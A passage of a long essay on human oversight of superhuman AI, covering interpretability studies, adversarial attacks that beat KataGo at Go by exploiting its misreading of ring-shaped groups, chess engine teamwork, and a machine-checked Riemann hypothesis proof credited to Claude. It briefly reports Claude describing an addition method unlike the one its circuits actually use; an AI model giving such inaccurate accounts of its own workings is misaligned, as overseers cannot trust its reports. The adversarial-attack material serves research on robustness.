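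The theorem also proves only that the information is present in the agent's choices, not that the agent uses it to plan. Every agent in the artificial environment failed completely at some goals, so the bound guaranteed nothing, but the recovered tables were still accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues hope that overseers will one day extract world models from agents that know more than they do. That would be very useful, but most real environments have far too many states to list, and people would still have to interpret the list.

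### A network that predicts orbits but not forces

Kepler could predict where a planet would be, and Newton could also say what force acted on it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a neural network that had learned to predict planets' positions had also learned what force acted on them.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and recorded the planets' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on these records to predict each next position. In solar systems outside its training data, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions.

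Next they trained the network further (fine-tuned it) to output the force on each planet in our solar system. The training data included the true force at 1% of the positions. By Newton's law, the force is *F* = *Gm*₁*m*₂/*r*², where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, *r* is the distance between them, and *G* is a constant. The network's forces were often wrong in both size and direction.

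To find out what law the network was following, if any, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of other solar systems. Then they ran a program that searches for a short formula to fit the network's outputs. On five samples of solar systems, the program found five different formulas, all nonsensical. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a simple statistical method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the program recovered Newton's law from that method's outputs all five times. They conclude that the network behaves as if it had learned a patchwork of heuristics.

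The comparison is a little unfair because the simple method received the planets' masses directly. A planet's own mass has almost no effect on its path, so nobody could work it out from the positions. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by supplying two true forces from every test system. In the experiment on our own solar system, they also rescaled each planet's forces so that the masses dropped out. The network then only had to predict forces that pointed towards the sun and varied correctly with distance, and it still did badly.

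The researchers also tested three language models from 2025, OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been trained on plenty of text about physics. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the results were poor, but the test covered only five solar systems. The numbers also weren't labelled as forces in the prompt, so even a person who knows Newton's law well might not have thought to use it.

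### How Newton's forces appeared

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network had failed and got a very different result by making three changes to its design.

Liu and colleagues first changed the coordinates from symbols to ordinary numbers. Vafa's team had divided each axis into 7,000 intervals and given every interval its own symbol. At the start of training, the symbols for neighbouring intervals were unrelated, so the network had to learn from the data which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues found that it had only partly succeeded. In its internal map, a circular orbit became four blurry clumps, and a network with such a poor map can hardly calculate 1/*r*².

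But with ordinary numbers, small errors build up from one prediction to the next until the predicted planet crashes into the sun or flies off to infinity. The second change was to add random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the right amount of noise, it predicted orbits better than networks that used symbols.

The improved network's internal activity still matched Kepler's account of orbits, based on ellipses, better than Newton's, based on force. Liu and colleagues established this using probes, which are simple formulas for estimating a quantity from a network's internal activity. When the network could use the last 100 positions, probes for the size and shape of the orbit's ellipse had an *R*² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit. Probes for the force reached only about 0.9.

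The third change limited the network to the two most recent positions, which reversed the pattern. Probes for the force reached 0.999, while those for the ellipse fell to about 0.9.

A short calculation suggests why. Over a short interval Δ*t*, a planet's next position is roughly

next ≈ 2 × current − previous + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends its path. Acceleration is force divided by mass, so restricting a network to two positions almost forces it to calculate something equivalent to the force. The restriction works only because all the planets in this experiment orbited a sun of the same mass. In the original experiment the suns' masses varied, and two positions aren't enough to work out how strongly a particular sun pulls.

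So transformers can represent Newton's forces, and the failure in the original experiment does not reflect a limit in principle on what they can learn. But the researchers knew the law in advance and chose a restriction to suit it. In a field whose laws are still undiscovered, nobody would know which restriction to choose.

The network that used 100 positions also made better long-range predictions than the one that used two, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who selected networks by accuracy alone would have kept the one that followed Kepler. The more accurate network had the shallower theory, which is good evidence for the first premise of the oversight argument, at least for a narrow system. That theory was still more than a heuristic, since Kepler's ellipses are compact and very nearly true, but they can't be used to predict what would happen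 if a passing star pulled on the planet.

A probe shows only that a quantity can be calculated from a network's activity. The network might not use that quantity, and with probes researchers can find only the quantities they think to look for.

The theorem about agents doesn't cover the orbit networks, so they don't contradict it. The networks have no goals and take no actions, and a planet can't move from any orbit to any other. The two papers also define a world model differently. Richens and colleagues require only that it predict the next state accurately, which the original network nearly did, while Vafa and colleagues require it to support new calculations about the same planets. A system can therefore have a world model by one definition but not the other, and an overseer needs the system to meet the more demanding definition whenever somebody puts it to a new use. The theorem fits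 agents that pursue goals that take many steps in games or software much better, although checking that such an agent succeeds often enough at every possible goal would be impractical.

### Features and what they represent

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out how it produces its answers. Beckmann and Queloz use findings from this work to distinguish three tiers of understanding: grasping concepts, grasping the state of the world, and grasping principles.

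The activity in one layer of a network is a long list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Concepts correspond to directions in that space, called *features*. The further the point lies in a feature's direction, the more strongly the network represents that concept. Anthropic's researchers found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to descriptions of the bridge in several languages and to photographs. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Such interventions show that the model uses a feature, which the study of Qwen's activity on ARC puzzles could not show.

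The second tier requires a network to connect its concepts into facts and keep track of changes. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, a small transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves, without being given the rules or a board. One move in Othello can change the colour of many discs, so the position is hard to work out from the moves. Probes could recover the contents of every square almost perfectly once researchers looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". When researchers altered the network's representation of a disc, the network produced moves that were legal on the altered board.

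Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello, with less favourable results. They took networks trained on the game and fine-tuned them on a little data to answer new questions about the board. The outputs often differed between games that had reached the same position. When a network had to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some discs wrong, though the legal moves on the reconstructed board were still correct. Learning to predict moves did help. After fine-tuning, a transformer already trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had no training before fine-tuning.

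The two sets of results are compatible if networks like these learn a real model of the board that is accurate mainly where the choice of moves depends on it. Beckmann and Queloz also report that Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its board model near the end of a game, when few squares are left and simpler shortcuts work well enough.

### From memorising to a rule

The third tier involves *circuits*, which are groups of components that carry out a particular calculation together. The clearest example comes from *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and does badly on everything else. After much more training, it fairly suddenly starts to get new examples right as well.

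Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small transformer that learned to add numbers arranged in a circle from 0 to 112, as Beckmann and Queloz recount. On this circle, 55 + 71 is 13, because the ordinary sum is 126 and counting returns to 0 after 112. The network soon got all its training examples right, but it took about 10,000 passes through them before it could do sums it had not seen.

By then it had found an elegant method. It treats each number as an angle, so that 55 is 55/113 of a full turn. To add two angles *x* and *y*, it uses formulas from school trigonometry such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. Then it gives every possible answer *c* a score, which is roughly

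score(*c*) = sum over *k* of cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers to add, and each *k* stands for a circle that turns *k* times as fast as the basic one. For the correct answer, 13, every cosine equals 1. The wrong answer 14 scores 0.998 on the basic circle, almost as high, but −0.61 on a circle that turns 40 times as fast. The network combines five circles of different speeds, and only the correct answer scores well on all of them.

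Nanda's team disabled different parts of the network at different stages of training and found that the change was more gradual than it looked. The circuit had long been growing while memorised answers still dominated the output. The score on new sums jumped only when training removed those memorised answers. For much of the training, then, testing the network's answers would have given a poor idea of what it had learned.

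The network made the switch only when training included a penalty for large internal numbers, which counted against storing a whole table of answers. The penalty works much like λ in Queloz and Beckmann's definition of depth, where λ is the weight given to simplicity relative to accuracy. So whether a network ends up with a table or a principle can depend on how people train it, much as the choice between Kepler and Newton depended on how many positions the network could use.

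Beckmann and Queloz argue that this circuit meets the main conditions that explanation-based accounts set for understanding, though it can't explain addition to anyone. The network is also tiny and does only one task, and its circuit stays fixed once training ends.

### How language models add

Researchers disagree about how to describe arithmetic in ordinary language models. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three medium-sized models represent numbers on a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and add them by a rotation similar to the one in Nanda's network. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin and colleagues instead describe a "bag of heuristics", in which each neuron responds to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range.

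Both descriptions fit part of what happens when Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Anthropic's researchers followed this sum using a method from *Circuit Tracing*, which replaces hard-to-read parts of a model with more interpretable ones that approximate them, and then maps how each step affects the next. The model works on the sum in several ways at once:

- One pathway estimates the size of the answer, and puts it at around 92.
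- Another looks only at the last digits. It has memorised that 6 + 9 ends in 5, which is an exact rule for the last digit of any such sum.
- The model then combines the two. The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, the correct answer.

If the estimate were too low, say 88, the same combination would give 85. Someone who knew the method could therefore expect some wrong answers to be off by exactly ten, which would puzzle anyone who assumed the model adds as people do on paper. Asking the model doesn't reveal the method. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but their map of the calculation showed the same parallel pathways as before.

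*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model. When asked, for example, which month comes six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. The researchers had expected it to move around a circle of twelve months, since its internal representations of the months form one. The same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in their part of the layer, do the addition for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers.

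Goodfire, the company where several of the researchers work, describes in *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* how these neurons split up the sum. For 6 + 8, one group finds the answer's remainder after division by 2, which is 0, so the answer is even. Another finds the remainder after division by 5, which is 4, and a third finds the last digit, also 4. Larger circles help determine the answer's overall size, and all these results together pick out 14.

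To show that the model uses this sum, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant activity from the plain problem 6 + 8 into unrelated questions about months. The model then usually answered "February". They could also change its answers by setting the circles directly, but only after boosting the signal tenfold, so Goodfire describes the account as incomplete.

Llama uses a single mechanism for four kinds of problem, as one would hope a system with deep understanding would, yet it gets 18% of the month questions wrong even when the interval is no longer than a year. Most of those errors occur when the answer falls after December. To find where some of the errors arose with longer intervals, such as twenty months after October, the researchers copied the activity from month questions that Llama had got wrong into plain addition problems. It then produced the correct sum, such as 30, 63% of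 the time. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum into a month, such as 30 into June. It is also surprisingly bad at this conversion when asked directly for a remainder after division by 12.

Someone would underestimate Llama after seeing only its wrong answers, but might suppose it could handle remainders after seeing only its right ones. Both models date from 2024, though, and leading models now work through hard problems at length before they answer. Because they can write out intermediate steps and check them, they may depend less on what a few neurons can do in one pass. These studies can't show whether the underlying mechanisms have also become more unified.

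### Several mechanisms behind one answer

As with addition, Claude 3.5 uses more than one pathway to complete a sentence about the sport that Michael Jordan plays. One pathway responds to the words "plays" and "sport" by promoting sports in general, including football. Another responds to Jordan's name by promoting basketball. Beckmann and Queloz call this arrangement a "motley mix" and compare it to a huge committee whose members differ greatly in expertise and mostly work alone. Some members understand the subject, while others recite the training data or follow crude associations.

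A model that combines several mechanisms can be very reliable when they agree, but it can go wrong when a poor mechanism outweighs a good one. Researchers found a circuit in language models that correctly follows the form of a logical argument. But the models were less likely to accept valid arguments with absurd premises, such as "All apples are vegetation, and all vegetation is an institution, so some apples are institutions." Mechanisms that respond to plausibility had outweighed the logic circuit, so the models gave wrong answers even though they contained a correct principle.

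The reverse is more dangerous for an overseer because nothing looks wrong. Suppose a tool for reading head scans has one mechanism that recognises blood and another that responds to the settings of a scanner used mainly for emergencies. As long as the hospital keeps that scanner, the two mechanisms will usually agree. After a run of correct results, the radiologist reasonably and correctly concludes that the tool recognises bleeding, but she can't tell from those results how much the scanner settings contribute.

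People rely on shortcuts too, and a radiologist may reach the right diagnosis partly because the patient looks ill. Beckmann and Queloz think the difference is that people can override their shortcuts and look for a few principles that cover many cases, whereas language models seem to have no central control over their mechanisms. That probably overstates how often busy people override their shortcuts. A more practical difference is that a radiologist's colleagues share many of the same shortcuts and have learned where they fail, but it might never occur to them that a model is relying on scanner settings.

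Researchers can sometimes tell good mechanisms from poor ones by inspecting a model. Jack Merullo and colleagues identified the parts of a model that each matter for only a few inputs and removed them. The model largely lost its ability to recite text and to answer factual questions from memory, but kept most of its ability to reason logically. But this work takes specialists a long time, so a radiologist can't request it before each diagnosis.

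She can more easily test the tool on cases where the suspected mechanisms would give different answers, such as scans of healthy patients from the emergency scanner. She would learn more from a few dozen of those than from thousands of routine scans. But someone has to suspect the scanner settings first, just as someone had to notice the rulers in the skin photographs.

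## Go and chess programs that beat people and still have blind spots

People can find a bad shortcut in a scanning tool only if they suspect the right one. In the board game Go, researchers used a second program to search for positions where a much stronger program goes wrong. The second program found a mistake that even amateurs can learn to recognise. Board games show most clearly that a program can outperform people and still have gaps in its understanding, because the best Go and chess programs have been stronger than any person for years and nobody disputes who won a game.

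### The ring

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*, and an opponent who fills the last of them captures the whole group. When two groups are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually survives. The same rules apply to groups that loop round and join up with themselves, often with enemy stones inside.

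KataGo, the strongest Go program available to download, learned by playing millions of games against itself. It combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that plays out possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could check how KataGo's network would respond to any position. At first it won by getting KataGo to end games too early. The team blocked that method and trained another attacker, which got KataGo to build a ring of stones, surrounded the ring from outside, and captured it.

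Amateurs can beat this attacker at Go, but it won 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo used 4,096 search steps per move, enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best people. The attacker still won 72% when KataGo used 10 million steps, which takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

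Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on a popular Go server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a professional beat practically anyone. The attacker won only 6% of its games against Leela Zero, a strong program it had not trained against, but Pelrine beat Leela Zero with the same idea. He seems to have understood the method well enough to adapt it to a new opponent.

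David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggests a cause in the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*. Roughly, the network seems to count a group's liberties by following its stones in every direction until they run out. In a ring they never run out, so it counts the same liberties repeatedly. Suppose a ring has four liberties and the stones attacking it have six. The ring will lose the race, but a network that goes round twice will count eight liberties and rate the ring as safe.

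Wu admits in another thread, *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, that he hasn't proved this. Part of his evidence comes from making small edits to positions. KataGo badly mispredicts which stones will survive when he adds a connection that closes a ring, but not when he makes other changes. If he is right, KataGo relies on a heuristic that works in more than 99.9% of ordinary positions, so the heuristic caused too few errors during training to be replaced.

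People had noticed the error before an automated search found it. Wu recalls testing several programs when the weakness first came to light, in about 2020 or 2021, and all of them misjudged rings. But the search was the first to show that a player could steer the game towards such positions and win almost every time.

### Attempts at repair

In December 2022, KataGo began starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from ring positions to correct this weakness. The original attacker soon stopped winning, but after the attacker was trained further, it won 47% of its games against the updated KataGo.

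In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested a later version of this repair and two others. In one, they trained an attacker and a defender in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they built a new program around a transformer, which can relate distant points on the board directly. KataGo's network at the time passed information mainly between neighbouring points. The table shows how often each program lost to an attacker trained against it.

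| Program under attack | Search steps per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, before the repairs | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in May 2024, with ring positions in its training | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program built around a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The repairs helped. In the nine-round experiment, the defender learned to win more than 95% of its games against each attacker it faced in training. Another new attacker won 81% of its games when the final defender used 512 search steps, but only 4% when it used 4,096. The defender's training didn't carry over well enough to new kinds of ring.

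In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of these experiments, Wu explains that rings vary in size, number of liberties, the safety of the stones inside, and many other features. These features combine into far more situations than a program will meet in training. Tseng and colleagues report that the variations their attackers found make little difference to a human defender.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combined transformer layers with layers of the older kind. In a test on 24 recorded games by the original attacker, this cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But the attacks in this test were fixed, and the earlier repairs had also done well against attacks that didn't adapt.

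Wu said in an interview that Go Magic published in March 2026 that KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly. He still considers the underlying problem unsolved, because some unusual combination can always make the network fail. Nate Morse, a Go teacher whom Frank Lantz interviewed in August 2026 for *Go Lives*, says that the most obvious ring attacks no longer work. KataGo has also gained transformer networks. According to *Transformers are here*, a post by AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, these networks misread complicated fights less often. These reports don't establish whether a newly trained attacker would still beat KataGo, as happened after the earlier repairs.

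Tseng's team also found a flaw unrelated to rings. Go has a rule against recreating an earlier board position. In certain positions, KataGo gives away two stones and then needs to capture one back, but this rule forbids the capture. An attacker that aimed for such positions won 91% of its games when KataGo used 512 search steps. Extra search helps KataGo more here than it does with rings. Wu found that switching to a different version of the rule changes who should win but not what the network predicts, so the network fails a simple what-if test about the rules of Go.

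### How far the human edge reaches

The ring is good evidence that people can have an advantage in overseeing a system that outperforms them. Rings can fool people at first, but Wu says that people often grasp the idea after a few examples, while networks need a great many. An amateur who knew about rings could have watched KataGo in 2022 and warned that it was about to lose a ring, even though she would have lost any ordinary game against it. But this advantage covers only one kind of position, which rarely comes up unless an opponent aims for it. If she overruled KataGo in other positions, she would nearly always make its play worse.

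Morse points out that the ring attack became famous because people can understand it so easily. He believes KataGo has many other weaknesses and sees no reason they should all be this simple. The known flaws are therefore a biased sample, since people are more likely to notice and publicise the ones they can understand.

Knowing how a program works can help even without such a flaw. In July 2026, the world's top player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one. The result doesn't mean that people have caught up, because Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 18 points. He also had five hours per game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during his turns, as 羊城晚报 (the Yangcheng Evening News) reported in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

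In the second game, Shin steered into a long and difficult opening sequence he had memorised with KataGo's help. It filled much of the board and left KataGo less room to catch up. Morse explains that KataGo can't take account of an opponent's memory, so it played as though Shin would have to work everything out on the spot. But in the first game, an odd early move had led Shin to think KataGo was using special settings to exploit him. He played too defensively, then too aggressively, and lost. An overseer can be wrong about a system in the same way, and acting on a wrong theory may be worse than having no theory.

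### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Programs can also contain knowledge that people lack. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for new chess ideas in AlphaZero and tried to teach them to four grandmasters.

The researchers first looked for directions in AlphaZero's internal activity that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it considered and rejected. These directions are similar to the features that interpretability researchers find in language models. Two filters then removed most of the candidates. An idea had to be teachable, so that a weaker version of AlphaZero could learn it from examples. It also had to be new, which meant that it fitted AlphaZero's games better than it fitted games between people.

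Each grandmaster first tried to find the best move in a set of positions that illustrated the ideas. They then saw AlphaZero's choices for those positions, without any explanation in words, and finally tried new positions based on the same ideas. All four matched AlphaZero's choices more often in the last stage than in the first.

The study had only four participants and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. The researchers also selected ideas that seemed easy to teach. The study therefore shows that experts can probably understand some superhuman play, but not how much. The result is still important because the ideas came from a program that was not trained on human games or designed to explain its play.

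Go players learn from KataGo in a similar way. Morse predicts how a change to a position will affect KataGo's estimate of the score. If he expects a gain of half a point and sees a loss of three, he looks for the reason and revises his theory. He worries more about weaker players who treat KataGo as an answer sheet, because they become far too confident that a move is right without knowing why.

KataGo's overall judgment is harder for people to learn than its individual ideas. Morse thinks Shin was better than KataGo at calculating sequences of moves in their match. KataGo's advantage was in judging which of several complicated outcomes was best. To do this, its network combines hundreds of internal signals, most of them obscure to people. A player can understand why one move works without knowing how KataGo arrived at a lead of 2.3 points.

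### When chess engines outgrew their partners

For a while, people working with chess programs could play better than the programs alone. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, world champion Garry Kasparov played a match against Veselin Topalov in which both could consult a computer. It ended 3–3, though Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov also describes a 2005 tournament open to any combination of people and machines. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill in directing the computers and comparing the results.

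David Manheim notes in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that chess programs did not pull far ahead of the best grandmasters until about a decade after Deep Blue. So at the time of that tournament, in 2005, a good player could still notice fairly often that a program had gone wrong. By the late 2010s there was little sign that human partners added anything in ordinary play, though no single match marks the point at which they stopped helping.

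A human partner who is good at spotting an engine's mistakes can still make its play worse. Suppose the engine chooses a bad move once in 100 moves, and its partner overrules half of the bad moves but also 5% of the good ones. In 1,000 moves, she will correct 5 mistakes and overrule about 50 good moves. As the engine improves, she has fewer mistakes to correct, so she has to become more selective to avoid making the play worse. The same arithmetic applies to teams of humans and AIs outside games.

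### Measuring skill that people can't judge

People who can't tell whether an engine's moves are good need another way to know whether it is better than they are. Manheim points out that in 1970, grandmasters could have graded a chess program's moves. By the late 1990s this would have started to fail, because the moves grandmasters preferred were not always the ones that won. Researchers avoid this problem by having programs play one another. The developers of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, still describe its strength by its results in engine championships.

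Competition also has limits, because it ranks programs against one another but doesn't show how close any of them is to perfect play. Researchers have computed the perfect move in every position of the board game Awari. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) recounts that when they checked two top programs that people had thought almost perfect, one had chosen a correct move only 82% of the time and the other 87%.

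A tournament also can't expose a weakness that all the entrants share and none can exploit. The leading Go programs all misjudged rings of stones, so their games against one another didn't reveal the problem. According to KataGo's training site, its ratings may be slightly inflated because its networks play only other KataGo networks.

The ring attack also contradicts the assumption that skill can be measured on one scale. In the Elo rating system, a player who wins a share *p* of games should be rated 400 × log₁₀(*p*/(1 − *p*)) points above the opponent, so a 97% win rate puts the attacker about 600 points above KataGo. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs, who should be rated far below KataGo. A rating is a good summary of how a program does against its usual opponents, but an overseer also needs to know how it does against someone looking for its weaknesses.

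Most work has no equivalent of a match between programs. Manheim imagines an AI system that detects a cancer too faint for any doctor to see. If doctors' opinions define the right answer, the system's correct detection will be marked as an error. The hospital could use later outcomes in place of a match and discover the mistake by checking which patients developed cancer a year later, but someone would have to think of checking.

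Treatment is harder to assess, because a patient's outcome shows only what happened under the treatment the doctors chose. If they always reject the AI's unusual suggestions, they will never learn whether those suggestions were better. A trial that randomly assigned patients to the AI's recommendation or the doctors' could tell them, but it would be slow, and doctors would have to accept some recommendations that look wrong to them. Without such a trial, it may be unclear whether the AI or the doctors are wrong when they disagree.

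### From games to other systems

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be one of the easier places to make AI reliable. The programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and self-play already trains the programs against an opponent that is trying to win. If they still have exploitable blind spots, AI will probably be harder to make reliable in more open-ended work. This is a strong reason not to assume that AI will stop making strange errors once it outperforms people on average.

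Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself, so it rarely saw positions that its own style of play didn't produce. A language model learns from a much wider range of material, including people's written explanations. KataGo's network also stays fixed during a match, so the same trick can work in game after game, while a person who had lost two rings of stones would start to watch for a third. An AI system that recorded its failures and learned from them might be harder to exploit repeatedly.

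The human advantage may not transfer to other work either. Pelrine could confirm that he had found a real flaw by winning the game, but a doctor who thinks she has found a flaw in a diagnostic tool may wait a year to learn whether she was right. Go players also agree on what counts as winning. In most other work, somebody first has to decide what a good result would be, and we can't tell from KataGo's strength or its blind spots whether people or AI are better at that.

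## Mathematical proofs that machines check and people do not yet understand

Mathematicians, like Go players, have an agreed standard of success, because a theorem either follows from the accepted axioms or it doesn't. A computer can check whether it follows, so mathematicians are unusually well placed to judge work they don't understand. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem in mathematics. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that there was no paper. Alpöge released the proof only as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language and proof checker.

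A day later, the communities that maintain Lean and its main library declared the proof correct. McBurnett's *After the heroes* (2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

### What the hypothesis says

The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, is about the zeta function. Dunn (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis, drawn*, an interactive guide that Claude wrote at Casey Dunn's request, starts from the sum

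ζ(*s*) = 1/1^*s* + 1/2^*s* + 1/3^*s* + 1/4^*s* + …

When *s* is 2, the sum is π²/6, or about 1.645. Leonhard Euler discovered that multiplying together one factor for each prime number gives the same result:

ζ(*s*) = 1/(1 − 2^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 3^−*s*) × 1/(1 − 5^−*s*) × …

The two agree because every whole number is a product of primes in exactly one way. Mathematicians can therefore learn about the primes by studying ζ. They extend ζ to complex numbers, where it equals zero at infinitely many points. Some of these zeros, at −2, −4, −6 and so on, are easy to find and called trivial. The hypothesis is that all the others have a real part of exactly 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given size stays as close as possible to its expected value.

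Yates (2026) explains in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results that begin "If the Riemann hypothesis is true, then". When the hypothesis was proved, their conclusions all became theorems, although nobody yet understood the proof.

### What Lean checks

Every step in a Lean proof must follow from definitions, axioms or earlier steps by one of a small number of rules. A fairly small program called the kernel checks each step. It applies the same rules however the author found the steps, and whether or not the author understood them.

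A correct Lean proof can still be useless if it proves the wrong statement. Suppose somebody defined "non-trivial zero" carelessly, so that no number met the definition. The claim that every non-trivial zero has a real part of 1/2 would then be true simply because there would be no non-trivial zeros to contradict it, and Lean would accept a very short proof of it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities' joint statement on Alpöge's proof, therefore covers much more than whether the kernel accepted the proof. It applies four criteria that the Xena Project, a blog about formal mathematics, had published eight days before the proof appeared. First, the formal statement must express the real hypothesis. The communities relied on the version in Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in Lean. Experts in number theory had already vetted that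 version. The code must also compile without errors, and dozens of people reported that it did.

The next risk was that the code proved a different statement under the same name. Volunteers put Mathlib's statement in a separate file that used none of Alpöge's code, and two independent programs confirmed that his theorem matched it exactly. Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, then checked the steps. Two of them come with a formal proof, based on set theory, that they can't accept a false proof. The kernels worked on an exported copy that couldn't run as a program, in case the original files contained malicious code.

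*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) records checks run by Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo. One of them listed every axiom behind the theorems, because an author could otherwise add the hypothesis itself as an axiom and every later step would be valid. Rubinstein found only Lean's three standard axioms. He ran the checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped check a proof partly credited to it. However, the checking programs produced the result, and other people got the same result on their own machines.

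### What people still have to read

People still have to read the statement and the definitions it uses. Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis is only a few lines long: if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor one of the trivial zeros, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. It excludes 1 because ζ has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. A reader also has to trust Mathlib's definition of ζ, which rests on many earlier definitions. Since mathematicians wrote these for general use and have proved many other theorems with them, they would probably have noticed a serious mistake.

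So the people who certified the proof had to understand the question very well but hardly needed to understand the answer. This counts against the third premise of the oversight argument, that oversight depends on understanding more than on performance, but only for one of an overseer's tasks, judging the output, and only where somebody can specify a correct output completely. Number theorists have had 167 years to agree on what the Riemann hypothesis says, whereas no hospital has a specification of a good diagnosis that a computer could check diagnoses against.

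### A proof that people wrote

A second claimed proof, written entirely by people, appeared on the same day. In *Hurried Announcement* (Vakil, 2026), Ravi Vakil, president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a draft in which Alessandro Masullo claimed to prove the generalized Riemann hypothesis, which extends the Riemann hypothesis to a large family of functions like ζ. Vakil wrote that the proof was looking good so far and that he had great faith in the judgement of Brian Conrad, a Stanford mathematician who had been studying it for months.

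According to 财联社's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026), a Chinese news report, Masullo had worked on the 940-page draft for about 12 years and planned to spend about a year revising it, but Alpöge's announcement prompted Vakil to release it early. Within about eight hours, mathematicians reading it with AI reported that an important calculation seemed to be wrong and that the conclusion was only a placeholder. Masullo said that the draft was not ready to circulate and that he knew it contained many errors.

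About ninety people and their coding agents then translated the draft into Lean, as McBurnett recounts. They found 293 statements that were false as printed, though some of these may be slips that Masullo can easily correct. More seriously, they found that the whole argument rests on one step equivalent to the hypothesis itself, so taking that step for granted means assuming what Masullo set out to prove. The draft was not a proof at the end of November, and Conrad says that a major revision is under way.

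The draft shows that expert understanding is an unreliable way to verify a very long argument. Conrad knew the subject deeply and gave extensive feedback, but the manuscript still seemed promising to him. People with AI tools and a proof checker found its central gap in days. The draft was unfinished, however, so it would be unfair to judge it against a finished proof.

### From 17 million lines towards an explanation

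Alpöge tried to write a version of his proof that people could read. His attempt ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. One person would need about 140 years to read the Lean code at one minute per line, eight hours a day and 250 days a year.

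Other people began to shorten and explain the proof almost immediately. Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, wrote two shorter versions of the code, and kernels also accepted the shortest. Rubinstein had Claude and two other AI systems draft an account in the style of a mathematics paper. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University directed Claude in drafting a shorter account.

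| Version | Length | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
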